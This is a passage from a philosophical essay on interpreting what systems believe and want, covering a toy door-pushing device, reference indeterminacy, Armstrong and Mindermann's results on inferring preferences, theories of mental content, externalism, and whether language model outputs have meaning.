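| open | closed | front door | back door | true | false |
| closed | open | back door | front door | false | true |
| closed | closed | neither | neither | false | false |

The truth value of every longer sentence depends only on those of Ga and Gb, so the two interpretations agree on every sentence in all four circumstances. We have to reinterpret the names and the predicate together, because if we swapped only the names, Ga would mean that the back door is open, and its truth value would change whenever exactly one door is open.

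The method works for any number of objects and any function f that rearranges them. A name that referred to an object d now refers to f(d), and a predicate now applies to f(d) exactly when it used to apply to d, so no sentence changes its truth value. In 1981 Putnam used a version of this argument to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" referred to cherries and "mat" to trees.

We might object that our use of the name a is causally connected to the front door and not to the back door. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we could reinterpret the words "causal connection" too. David Lewis thought Putnam had misunderstood the objection, which was that the connection itself determines what the name refers to, whatever our sentences about it mean. If Lewis is right, causal connections can rule out swapping the doors. They help less with "gavagai",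 because light that comes from a rabbit also comes from its attached parts.

Saul Kripke gave an example from arithmetic in 1982. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. We would say she means addition by "plus", but all her past answers also fit *quus*, a function that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If she means quus, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5. She would answer 125, but Kripke argued that this doesn't show she means addition. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and we can't tell which answers are mistakes until we know which function she means.

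### Trading beliefs against goals

In these examples we changed what words refer to. We can also attribute different beliefs to a system if we change the goals we attribute to match. The table compares our original interpretation of the door device with two others. Doing nothing always has a utility of 0.

| Interpretation | Credence in "open" at the start | After one report of "open" | Utility of pushing an open door | Utility of pushing a closed door |
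|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the door shut | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| Wants to push shut doors | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.97 | 1 | −9 |

After the sensor reports "open" once, a device that wants the door shut thinks the door is probably open, and expects a utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from pushing. A device that wants to push shut doors thinks the door is probably shut, and also expects 0.6 from pushing. The second device's reasoning is sound if it believes that the sensor is wrong 80% of the time, because by Bayes's theorem it should then lower its credence in "open" after an "open" report.

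The cautious device starts out fairly sure that the door is open, and it assigns a utility of −9 to pushing a closed one. After one "closed", its credence in "open" is still 0.69, but the expected utility of pushing is 0.69 − 0.31 × 9, or about −2.1, so it does nothing. Like the other two devices, it pushes if and only if x is above 0.

Chalmers gives a common principle for identifying desires, which is roughly that a system desires something if it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. We can apply this principle only if we already know what the system believes. Economists have the same difficulty when they try to infer what people want from their choices. If someone chooses between two actions in each of ten situations, ten probabilities describe their behaviour completely. But in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and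 Rust (2026) count 211 numbers in the preferences and beliefs behind that behaviour, including how much the person values the future.

Some ambiguity remains even if we know what someone believes and how they plan. Suppose a hiker always takes the shortest route to a hut. She may care only about reaching the hut, or she may also gain 3 points of utility on entering a wood and lose 3 on leaving it. The points cancel on every route to the hut, so both accounts predict the same choices if she doesn't mind when she gains or loses them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that behaviour in one environment, however much of it we observe, determines rewards only up to adjustments of this kind.

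If someone reroutes the path so that it no longer enters the wood, the two accounts can predict different choices. A hiker who gains 3 points for taking the path now keeps them, and might take it even if it is now longer. According to Rawat and Rust, observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the corresponding problem for beliefs, namely which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, given that its behaviour doesn't fully determine its model of the world.

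### Planners and rewards

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well by its own lights. People often don't, and allowing for this makes the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using three functions:

- A *policy* π gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- A *reward function* R gives a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it.
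- A *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy. It includes all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. We assume we know the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help us choose between compatible pairs.

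Consider a single situation with two actions, pushing a door and leaving it alone, and two reward functions, one that favours pushing and one that favours leaving. There are four possible planners: choose the favoured action, choose the other action, always push, or always leave. If we know that the agent pushes, four combinations remain:

- It values pushing and chooses what it values.
- It values leaving and chooses the opposite of what it values.
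- It values pushing, but would push anyway.
- It values leaving, but would push anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem implies that we can't learn anything about what an agent values from its behaviour alone. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy. So whatever someone with only this evidence does on the agent's behalf, there is a possible reward function by which their loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

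An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them, and find three absurd pairs that are very simple by this standard:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
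- The person values *not* doing what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy with very little extra code. The absurd pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are close to as simple as a compatible pair can be.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also leaves behavior unchanged. If p is a planner, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. For example, a person who wants to be healthy and mostly chooses well for that goal behaves exactly like a person who wants to be ill and mostly chooses badly for that goal. Reversing two signs takes almost no extra code, so simplicity hardly helps us choose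 between the two descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. The sensible pair has to include detailed facts about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as irrational, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

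The sensible pair is complex, but so is the policy. If people's behaviour comes from goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the policy might also compute it from those two parts. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra symbols, so the sensible pair would be simpler. But the difference would be only those few symbols, and a different programming language could reverse it.

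### What the algorithm adds

This result is about behaviour, and we might hope that knowing the algorithm would resolve the ambiguity. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his were stronger. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose.

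We might be able to tell which from her algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's manner, and calls if the chance is below one half, she seems to want to please Bob. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this inference works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If the number calculated from Bob's manner is really her chance of losing, someone running the same code wants the money.

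Armstrong's 2020 essay *Learning human preferences* makes the point more generally. Suppose a diagram of an agent shows a module for beliefs and a module for preferences, which both receive observations and influence a third module that selects actions. We can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram's structure. An even simpler labelling treats nearly the whole agent as the action selector and reduces beliefs and preferences to wires that pass information along.

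Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about beliefs and preferences, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption counts against interpreting x in the door device as the strength of a desire to push that grows with each "open", since x changes with every report. But even if x is a credence, the assumption doesn't settle whether x above 0 is a belief that the door is open or that it is shut.

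### Charity

The principle of charity can settle that question. It favours the interpretation on which the device wants the door shut, because the device is usually right about the door if x above 0 means that the door is open, and usually wrong if it means that the door is shut. If we know that doors are open only half the time, charity can also rule out the cautious interpretation, because the device would have no good reason to start with a credence of 0.9.

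Economists often make a similar assumption, called *rational expectations*, that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Suppose the device really is cautious and is wrong about how often doors are open. An economist who assumes its beliefs are correct will conclude that it minds pushing a closed door only as much as it likes pushing an open one. If someone then corrects its starting credence to 0.5, the economist will expect its behavior to stay the same. But after three reports, the device will push only if all three were "open".

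Sometimes it is safer to assume what people's goals are. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers assumed that the players wanted to win, which is reasonable unless someone has paid a player to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that we must all share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They infer this because we often agree about each other's preferences, and observation and simplicity alone wouldn't lead us to agree. These assumptions are riskier for AI systems, because their goals might be unlike ours, which is partly why we want to discover them. June Ku has nevertheless built a form of charity into a formal procedure for interpreting brains.

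Charity does little to settle which interpretation is right for "gavagai" or the exchanged doors. A belief that there is a rabbit nearby is true in the same circumstances as a belief that there are attached rabbit parts nearby, so neither translation makes more of the speaker's beliefs true. We could say that she probably has the beliefs we would have, but Quine would ask how we know that our own word "rabbit" doesn't refer to rabbit parts.

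### Natural properties and simple theories

In the 1980s Lewis proposed that some properties are better candidates than others for what our words and thoughts are about. *Natural* properties are those whose instances really resemble each other, such as having a certain mass. Other properties group things arbitrarily. On his view, if two interpretations fit the rest of the evidence equally well, the one with more natural properties is correct.

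Naturalness can settle Kripke's and Putnam's cases, because addition is more natural than quus, and being open is more natural than being a door whose counterpart is open. Rabbits also seem more natural than undetached rabbit parts, though less clearly. Among the absurd pairs, naturalness counts against the one in which a person values doing whatever they do, since those actions may have nothing else in common. It doesn't rule out the pair in which the person values nothing, but Lewis's requirement that beliefs and desires give good reasons for behaviour does. Naturalness can't settle whether the door device believes that the door is open or shut, because both properties are equally natural.

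The drawback is that we have to accept an objective ranking of properties by naturalness, which nobody has worked out in enough detail to apply to difficult cases. Even if such a ranking exists, people also think about mortgages and weekends, which are presumably not very natural. And a neural network might use a feature that predicts its data well but seems arbitrary to us.

Preferring simple theories of reference may avoid the need for such a ranking. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright each argued that, under certain conditions, the simpler theory of what a speaker's words refer to is more likely to be true. Preferring simplicity would exclude Quine's alternatives, which need complicated adjustments elsewhere in the language. Calvo Garzon replies with an alternative that he says is just as simple in structure as the ordinary theory.

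Wright also suggested comparing the theories' psychological simplicity. Calvo Garzon thinks this might be reasonable if people have a language of thought with a logical syntax. But he argues that psychological simplicity favours neither theory if the mind works like the recurrent networks of the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, which process a sentence word by word and carry information forward from earlier words.

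A simple description can also be useful in practice. A reader of *Learning human preferences* gave the example of hockey teams, which change ends between periods. Describing the players by what each team wants makes it much easier to explain what happens after the change. Armstrong answered that a division that is easy for humans, who already understand minds, might not be simple for another kind of agent. The example gives us a reason to attribute some goal to each team, but it doesn't establish which goal, because a team that wanted to lose and was very bad at losing would also start skating the other way.

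### Which correlations hold in practice

*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) treats connecting symbols to things as a practical problem that algorithms need to solve at least partly, by empirical means. An earlier Armstrong essay, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, proposes that a variable inside an agent is a symbol for something outside it, in a given set of environments, if knowing the variable lets us predict that thing well there.

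Suppose we train a network to distinguish black cats from white dogs. Within its training environment, its output is as much a symbol for "black" as for "cat", and Armstrong thinks the question of which it really means has no answer there. We can find out which it tracks in the wider environment by showing it a white cat. Similarly, a thermostat's internal variable predicts the temperature well in a laboratory, but less well if the sun is shining on the thermometer. Armstrong says the thermostat is better described in those conditions as measuring the current in its wire.

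From this point of view, "gavagai" is not much of a problem. We can test whether the speaker's brain state predicts rabbits better than it predicts storms or food. If no situation she could ever meet would distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, the two terms are synonyms for her. We might also look for separate states in her brain that stand for "part" and "attached", and check whether they are active when she says "gavagai".

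This is a sensible way to interpret a network or an animal, because it turns many questions about meaning into experiments. But it misses some distinctions that seem real. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so no experiment could use a triangle that has one property and lacks the other. Yet a student can believe that a triangle has equal sides without yet believing that it has equal angles. To distinguish the student's beliefs, we would have to look at how she reasons with them.

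The test also doesn't determine whether x represents "open" or "closed", because x predicts both equally well, with the signs reversed. The correlation can show that x is about the door, but we need charity or some further fact to decide whether x means "open" and the device wants the door shut, or x means "closed" and the device wants to push doors that are already shut.

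## Theories of what gives a state its content without sentence-like symbols

Philosophers have proposed that whether x in the door device means "open" or "closed" could depend on what causes x, what selection or training favoured it for, what the system does with it, what structure it shares with the world, or which interpretation makes the best sense of the system. None of these proposals requires a state to consist of symbols, so they could apply to x, a neuron or a pattern of activity in a network.

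### What causes a state

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. On this theory, the person's state represents "cat or crumpled paper", because both cause it, and the person hasn't made a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. The door device has the same problem. When the door is closed, mistaken reports sometimes leave x above 0. If x being above 0 represented everything that can cause it, it would represent that the door is open or closed, and it could never be false.

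In 1981 the American philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of content on information instead. In his terms, a state R *indicates* C if and only if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels began to ring them too, a ring would no longer indicate that a person was there.

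By this strict standard, x doesn't indicate anything about the door. If there have been n more reports of "open" than of "closed", the probability that the door is open is 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ + 1), which gets close to 1 but never reaches it. But x does indicate n, since x is 1.386 exactly when n is 1. We could include a perfectly working sensor in the background conditions, but then we'd need to say what "working" means without assuming that x is supposed to be about the door.

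Because a state can represent something falsely but can't indicate it falsely, Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Roughly, R represents C if and only if some process such as learning recruited R both to indicate C and to cause a certain movement. He saw a difficulty with some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets then seem to misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

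Dretske replied that definite contents require an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If the door device could learn to use draughts, then sounds, then a camera, the content of x could be the door, but not any fixed list of signals. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once learning ends at death. The requirement would also rule out innate perceptual states that represent things, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content at all.

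Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, doesn't use functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a state R means *dog* on this theory if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that dogs cause R.
- Anything else that causes R does so only because dogs do, while dogs don't cause R only because the other thing does.
- This dependence holds at the present time, and isn't merely a fact about how R developed.

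A fox in bad light can cause an internal state, R, only because it looks like a dog and dogs cause R. Dogs would still cause R if foxes didn't. So R means *dog*, and someone in whom a fox causes R has mistaken the fox for a dog.

The theory gives the wrong answer for the door device. If we cover the sensor, doors no longer affect x, but a signal on the wire still would. If we cut the wire, neither would. The door's effect on x therefore depends on the signal's effect and not the other way round, so x means the signal. In a device with many kinds of sensor, x would instead have no content. The door's effect on x would not depend on any single signal, but each signal could still change x with all the sensors covered, so there would be no one law on which the others depend. Fodor could reply that the possible signals from doors form an open-ended list with no law of its own. This is plausible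 for people, who can find out about a door in countless ways, but not for a device with one wire.

Critics also ask why foxes should cause R only because dogs do. The natural answer is that we mistake foxes for dogs, but this already assumes that R means *dog*.

### What a state is for

*Teleological* theories start with biological functions. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is its function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't pump blood. If content depends on functions like this, a state can have content and still be wrong.

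The usual example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things in its habitat are flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog has mistaken the pellet for food.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on its *consumer*, the system that uses it. The content is the condition that had to hold for that use to succeed, on the occasions when it helped the system's ancestors survive and reproduce. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the state that triggers a frog's snapping means that there is frog food there. The state needn't have been reliable, only right often enough for snapping to be worthwhile.

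On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it was selected for responding to. Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrients, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to nutrients. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet therefore represents it correctly. The frog can still make mistakes, since a frog with a certain kind of brain damage snaps at the experimenter's hand and even at its own limbs.

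Paul Pietroski invented a harder case for Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to look at red things. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu means that there are fewer snorf this way. But a modern kimu may never have met a snorf, and it will walk over to a red flag that someone has planted in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts the result. She asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since it can't see that something is nutritious. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the kimu see red, but according to Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Neander restricts it to low-level states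 that don't involve concepts, so explaining beliefs about mortgages, for example, would take more than her theory.

An engineer gave the door device its functions, but the engineer's intentions already have content, so we can't use them to explain what content is. Suppose instead that a factory wires up thousands of devices at random, installs them in houses, and copies the ones in houses with the lowest heating bills. Eventually the factory produces our device. Pushing reduced the bills only when the door was open, so on Millikan's theory x above 0 means "open" and not "closed", without any appeal to charity. But pushing reduced the bills only if it was also cold outside, so it seems that x above 0 should mean that the door is open *and* it is cold. Neander avoids this because the device has no thermometer, and selection can't have favoured a response to cold that no device had. She also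 excludes the signal as the content, because the factory's procedure favoured responding to the signal only as a means of responding to the door.

Both theories make content depend on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of him that walks and talks as he does. On both theories the duplicate would have no beliefs, because without a history of selection or learning it would have no functions of the relevant kind. Many people find this absurd. Teleological theorists can answer that they are trying to discover what beliefs are, as chemists discovered what water is, and that our reactions to imaginary duplicates are weak evidence about this. Trained networks, unlike the duplicate, have a history, because training keeps the changes that improve performance.

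### What a state does

If we found a sign in someone's brain that followed the rules for & in the small formal language, it would be hard to deny that the sign means "and". *Conceptual-role* theories extend this idea to other contents. On these theories, a state means that the door is open if and only if it has the causal role that goes with this content. That role includes what leads to the state, what the system infers from it and what actions it helps to cause. Block defended a version that counts only the role inside the head, while Gilbert Harman also counted causes and effects outside it.

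These theories can distinguish the belief that a triangle has equal sides from the belief that it has equal angles, because the two play different roles in reasoning. But they give x very little content. Someone who believes that a door is open may expect a draught, worry about the cat getting out and infer that the door isn't locked, whereas x only goes up and down with the device's signals and triggers a push. On Block's version, x's role would be the same if the sensor detected a lamp instead.

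The main objection is *holism*. If every connection matters, two people who disagree about anything to do with doors have different concepts of a door, and so can't disagree about whether one is open. Likewise, attaching a buzzer that sounds when x is above 0 would change x's content. One reply is that only some connections count, for example that a bachelor is unmarried but not that bachelors are untidy. Quine argued that no principled line separates the two kinds. Harman replied that roles can be more or less similar, and that similar roles are enough for everyday purposes. That seems right for the buzzer, but we then need a measure of similarity, and the theory no longer gives exact conditions for two people to believe the same thing.

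### What a state resembles

A map represents a town partly because distances on the paper are proportional to distances between places in the town. On *structural* theories, a set of states represents a set of things if the states can be paired with the things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Robert Cummins distinguished this kind of content from a representation's *target*, the thing the system is using it to represent. If you use a map of one town to find your way around another, the map's structure still matches the first town, and the error is the mismatch between that content and your target, the second town.

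The mathematician Max Newman raised the main objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we may choose any relations, a set of things can have any structure that its number of members allows. For example, after at most one report, x is −1.386, 0 or 1.386. A teapot, the Moon and a sonnet can be listed in six orders, and in each one the relation "comes earlier in the list" matches "is less than" for the values of x. If matching structure were enough for representation, x would represent these three things in six ways. This is similar to Putnam's argument about the rock, where the match also came from choosing the groups afterwards.

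We can reply by restricting which relations count, both in the system and in the world. Nicholas Shea requires that the system use the match. In a rat's brain, some cells respond to particular places, and cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. If the rat plans routes with these links, their match with real distances helps explain how it reaches food, whereas a match with an arbitrary list wouldn't. Restricting the relations doesn't always settle what a state represents, because the order of the values of x matches both the order of the probabilities that the door is open and the order of the numbers of reports. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that two neural networks can arrange their internal states in similar ways although they respond to different properties of the input, so a mapping from a network's states to the world doesn't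 show that the network represents the world.

### What makes the best sense

*Interpretationists* begin with the whole system. Daniel Dennett held that a system believes something if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Lewis added that the interpretation must fit the platitudes of our ordinary theory of persons. In 2020 Robert Williams argued that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a subject's beliefs and actions most reasonable given its evidence, not just consistent with each other.

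The device easily meets Dennett's condition, since we can predict its behavior by assuming that it wants the door shut and updates its credence with each report. But we can also predict the same behavior by assuming that it wants to push doors that are already shut and thinks the sensor is usually wrong. Williams's condition would rule out the second interpretation, because that opinion of the sensor would be unreasonable.

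Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any version of interpretationism that considers only behaviour. Its designers have stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine looks up the reply. We could predict its replies by treating it as intelligent, yet it seems to understand nothing. One response is that no such machine could exist. With ten sensible choices for each of 100 words, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A better response is to require that the interpretation also fit the internal causes of behaviour. But an interpretationist who accepts this needs an account of how internal states relate to beliefs, which is what the other theories were meant to provide.

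### Information, use and error

Many authors now combine parts of these theories. Suppose we add a second register to the door device that always contains a copy of x but doesn't affect anything else. The copy carries the same information about the door as x does. Now suppose instead that a random number determines whether the device pushes. The number controls the behaviour but carries no information about the door. Neither the copy nor the number seems to represent the door for the device, so neither carrying information nor controlling behaviour seems to be enough on its own.

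This suggests two requirements. The *information condition* is that a state must correlate with what it represents under the relevant circumstances. The *use condition* is that it must affect later processing or behaviour in a way that fits what it represents. Dretske's later theory already included both, since it required that a state be recruited to indicate something and to cause a movement. The use condition also helps determine which of the many things a state correlates with is the one it represents. If the device's task is to shut open doors, pushing when x is above 0 fits the content "open" but not "closed".

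Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds a third requirement for language models, that a state must be able in principle to *misrepresent*. We want representations to explain failures as well as successes, and a state that always counted as accurate couldn't explain failures. In her imaginary example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if some state of BERT can represent a noun as a verb. According to Harding, such a state is incorrect if it leads the rest of the network, working in its usual way, to treat the input as having a property that it lacks.

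All three conditions allow x to represent the door. It correlates with the door, it controls the pushing, and it can be above 0 when the door is closed, which makes the device push a door that is already shut. On their own, the conditions also allow x to represent the majority of the signals, which it could misrepresent if the adder were faulty. The task rules this out, because the device fails if the door stays open, even if it counts the signals correctly.

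For Shea, a system's task is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The task is easier to specify for a network than for an animal, because engineers choose which behaviour to reward in training. But language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it may be unclear which behaviour is the task. Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for different theories rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. Theorists still disagree, for example, about whether a frog that functions perfectly but lives among pellets misrepresents anything.

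### Twin Earth

On nearly all of these theories, content depends partly on things outside the system, a view known as *externalism*. Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for it in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, nobody could tell the two liquids apart. An Earthling living then had a counterpart on Twin Earth who was the same inside in every relevant way (ignoring the water in their bodies). But the Earthling's word "water" referred to H₂O, and the counterpart's referred to XYZ.

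Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the content of a person's beliefs also depends on how other people use words. A patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. If his community had used "arthritis" for thigh pain as well, the same patient with the same brain could have been right.

If externalists are right, even a complete record of internal states isn't enough to work out a state's full content. We saw this on a small scale when we moved the door device's wire to a lamp sensor. Two exact copies of a neural network could also represent different things if they had different histories or surroundings. Interpretation may still be possible, because an interpreter can also look at the training data and the surroundings.

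Externalism leaves a puzzle about behaviour. The Earthling and the counterpart both reach for a glass when thirsty, and it seems that something they share should explain this. Block calls the shared part *narrow* content and the part that depends on the surroundings *wide* content. If you and I each think "I am in danger of being run over", our thoughts are about different people but have the same narrow content, and we both jump aside. Ned Block could also know that Ned Block is in danger and not jump, if he believed that he was Napoleon.

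For Block, narrow content determines a function from contexts to what a thought is about. Your context and the thought "I" give you, and mine give me. For x above 0, the function might look like this:

- With a sensor on the door: the door is probably open.
- With a sensor on the lamp: the lamp is probably on.

We can work out this function from the device alone, and it is enough to predict when the device will push. But the function isn't true or false, and it is hard to put into words. If we allow any sensor, the narrow content of x above 0 may be only that whatever usually sends the first signal is probably present. To know whether an AI system has plans about a particular person, we need the wide content.

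### Whether language models mean anything

Language models learn mostly from text, which makes them an unusual test for these theories. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because it has no contact with what words are about. Many current models also learn from images and act through software, but externalists have a reply that applies even to models trained only on text.

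In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave an example of how a word's history can determine what it refers to. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This is her only belief about him, and it is false, because the proof was Gödel's. But when she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its names from people who use them to refer to things. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that a word's history doesn't generally explain its reference.

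In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) think that philosophers developed externalism with humans in mind and included human features that reference doesn't need. On one theory of names, for example, Lucy's mental file on Peano is about whoever is the main causal source of the information in it, even if most of that information is false. In Cappelen and Dever's version for machines, an AI system can refer to an object if the object is the main causal source of a body of information that the system received in training, even if the system has no intention to refer. When choosing between interpretations of a system, they favour the one on which it knows the most.

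Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it answers questions, and argue that these involve other mental capacities, such as understanding the question and having beliefs in order to know the answer. Someone who thinks ChatGPT only appears to answer questions will reject the starting point, and Cappelen and Dever devote much of their case to defending a literal reading of such observations.

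In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' outputs don't have literal meanings, because words need certain intentions behind them to have such meanings and language models don't have those intentions.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that this is what she means. But what she said is still false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They argue that this holds for all words, because any set of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker's intentions determine which language's conventions apply. The intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal, separate from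 her concept of the sports equipment, and that this concept caused her to speak.

They give several reasons for the second premise. A language model divides text into *tokens*, frequent strings of characters that often don't match units of meaning. It converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or baseball. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing about the numbers it uses marks them as language. Finally, it is trained to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about tokens.

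These reasons are weaker than the first premise. The list of numbers for "bat" is the same whether the text is about caves or baseball, but only at the input. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the model's state at "bat" differs between the two cases. This difference affects the model's next words. A nerve signal isn't labelled as coming from the eye or the ear either, yet people see and hear. And natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, but people have beliefs about much else. Whether a model has anything like Sita's two concepts depends on what its internal states do, and we can't infer the answer from its training objective.

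Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better objection to Cappelen and Dever's principle. Millions of people are named Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model learned about the name, the principle implies that the name refers to the boxer even in a reply that gives another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the model has a separate file for the customer, with the customer's own records as its source. But that information arrives during the conversation, so they would have to extend the principle beyond training.

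Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If all its texts looked the same as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same connection strengths and give the same outputs. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist would expect this result and compare it to the Twin Earth thought experiment: the two models would be the same inside, but their words would have different meanings because they have different histories. We can't use the example to decide who is right unless we already know whether a history of use is enough to give a model's words meaning.

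If a language model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them to a trail left by an ant in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. Readers can't help interpreting the trail as if a competent speaker had written it. When a model answers that bats are mammals that can fly, we take "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant and true, and so we can learn from it.

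Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider an intermediate position, on which a model's outputs can have meaning even if the model has no beliefs. A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, and they argue that even new text from a model could inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. This is harder to maintain when a model introduces a new name for something and goes on to use it, because there is no earlier human use from which the name could inherit its reference. If the name does refer, the simplest explanation may be that the model intended it to. An interpretationist can accept this if attributing intentions explains the model's behaviour well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also want to find a concept inside the model that explains its use of the name.

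## Formal procedures for reading beliefs and goals from a mechanism

None of these theories gives a procedure for finding out what a particular brain or network believes. Some researchers have tried to supply one, or at least to state conditions exact enough to prove theorems about. The most ambitious attempt tries to derive a person's beliefs and values from the physics of their brain. Others cover only part of that derivation, and we can apply several of them to the door device by hand.

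### A program for interpreting brains

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is roughly Lewis's problem about Karl, written as a computer program. Ku wanted an AI system to be able to work out what people value and act on it. As *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains, the program's input is a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the program looks for a *decision algorithm*, which describes the person in terms of credences and preferences. It selects the algorithm by three criteria:

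- The algorithm's structure must match the causal structure of the brain's processes.
- The algorithm should compress the person's behaviour as much as possible, which means reproducing it from a short description.
- The interpretation should be charitable, so that the person comes out as coherent and as choosing sensible means to their ends.

Suppose we gave the program the door device instead of a brain. A list pairing every possible series of reports with the right response would reproduce the device's behaviour, but it would do badly on the first two criteria, because no part of it corresponds to x and it is much longer than the device's own rules. Charity excludes the perverse agents that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which always choose what they value least.

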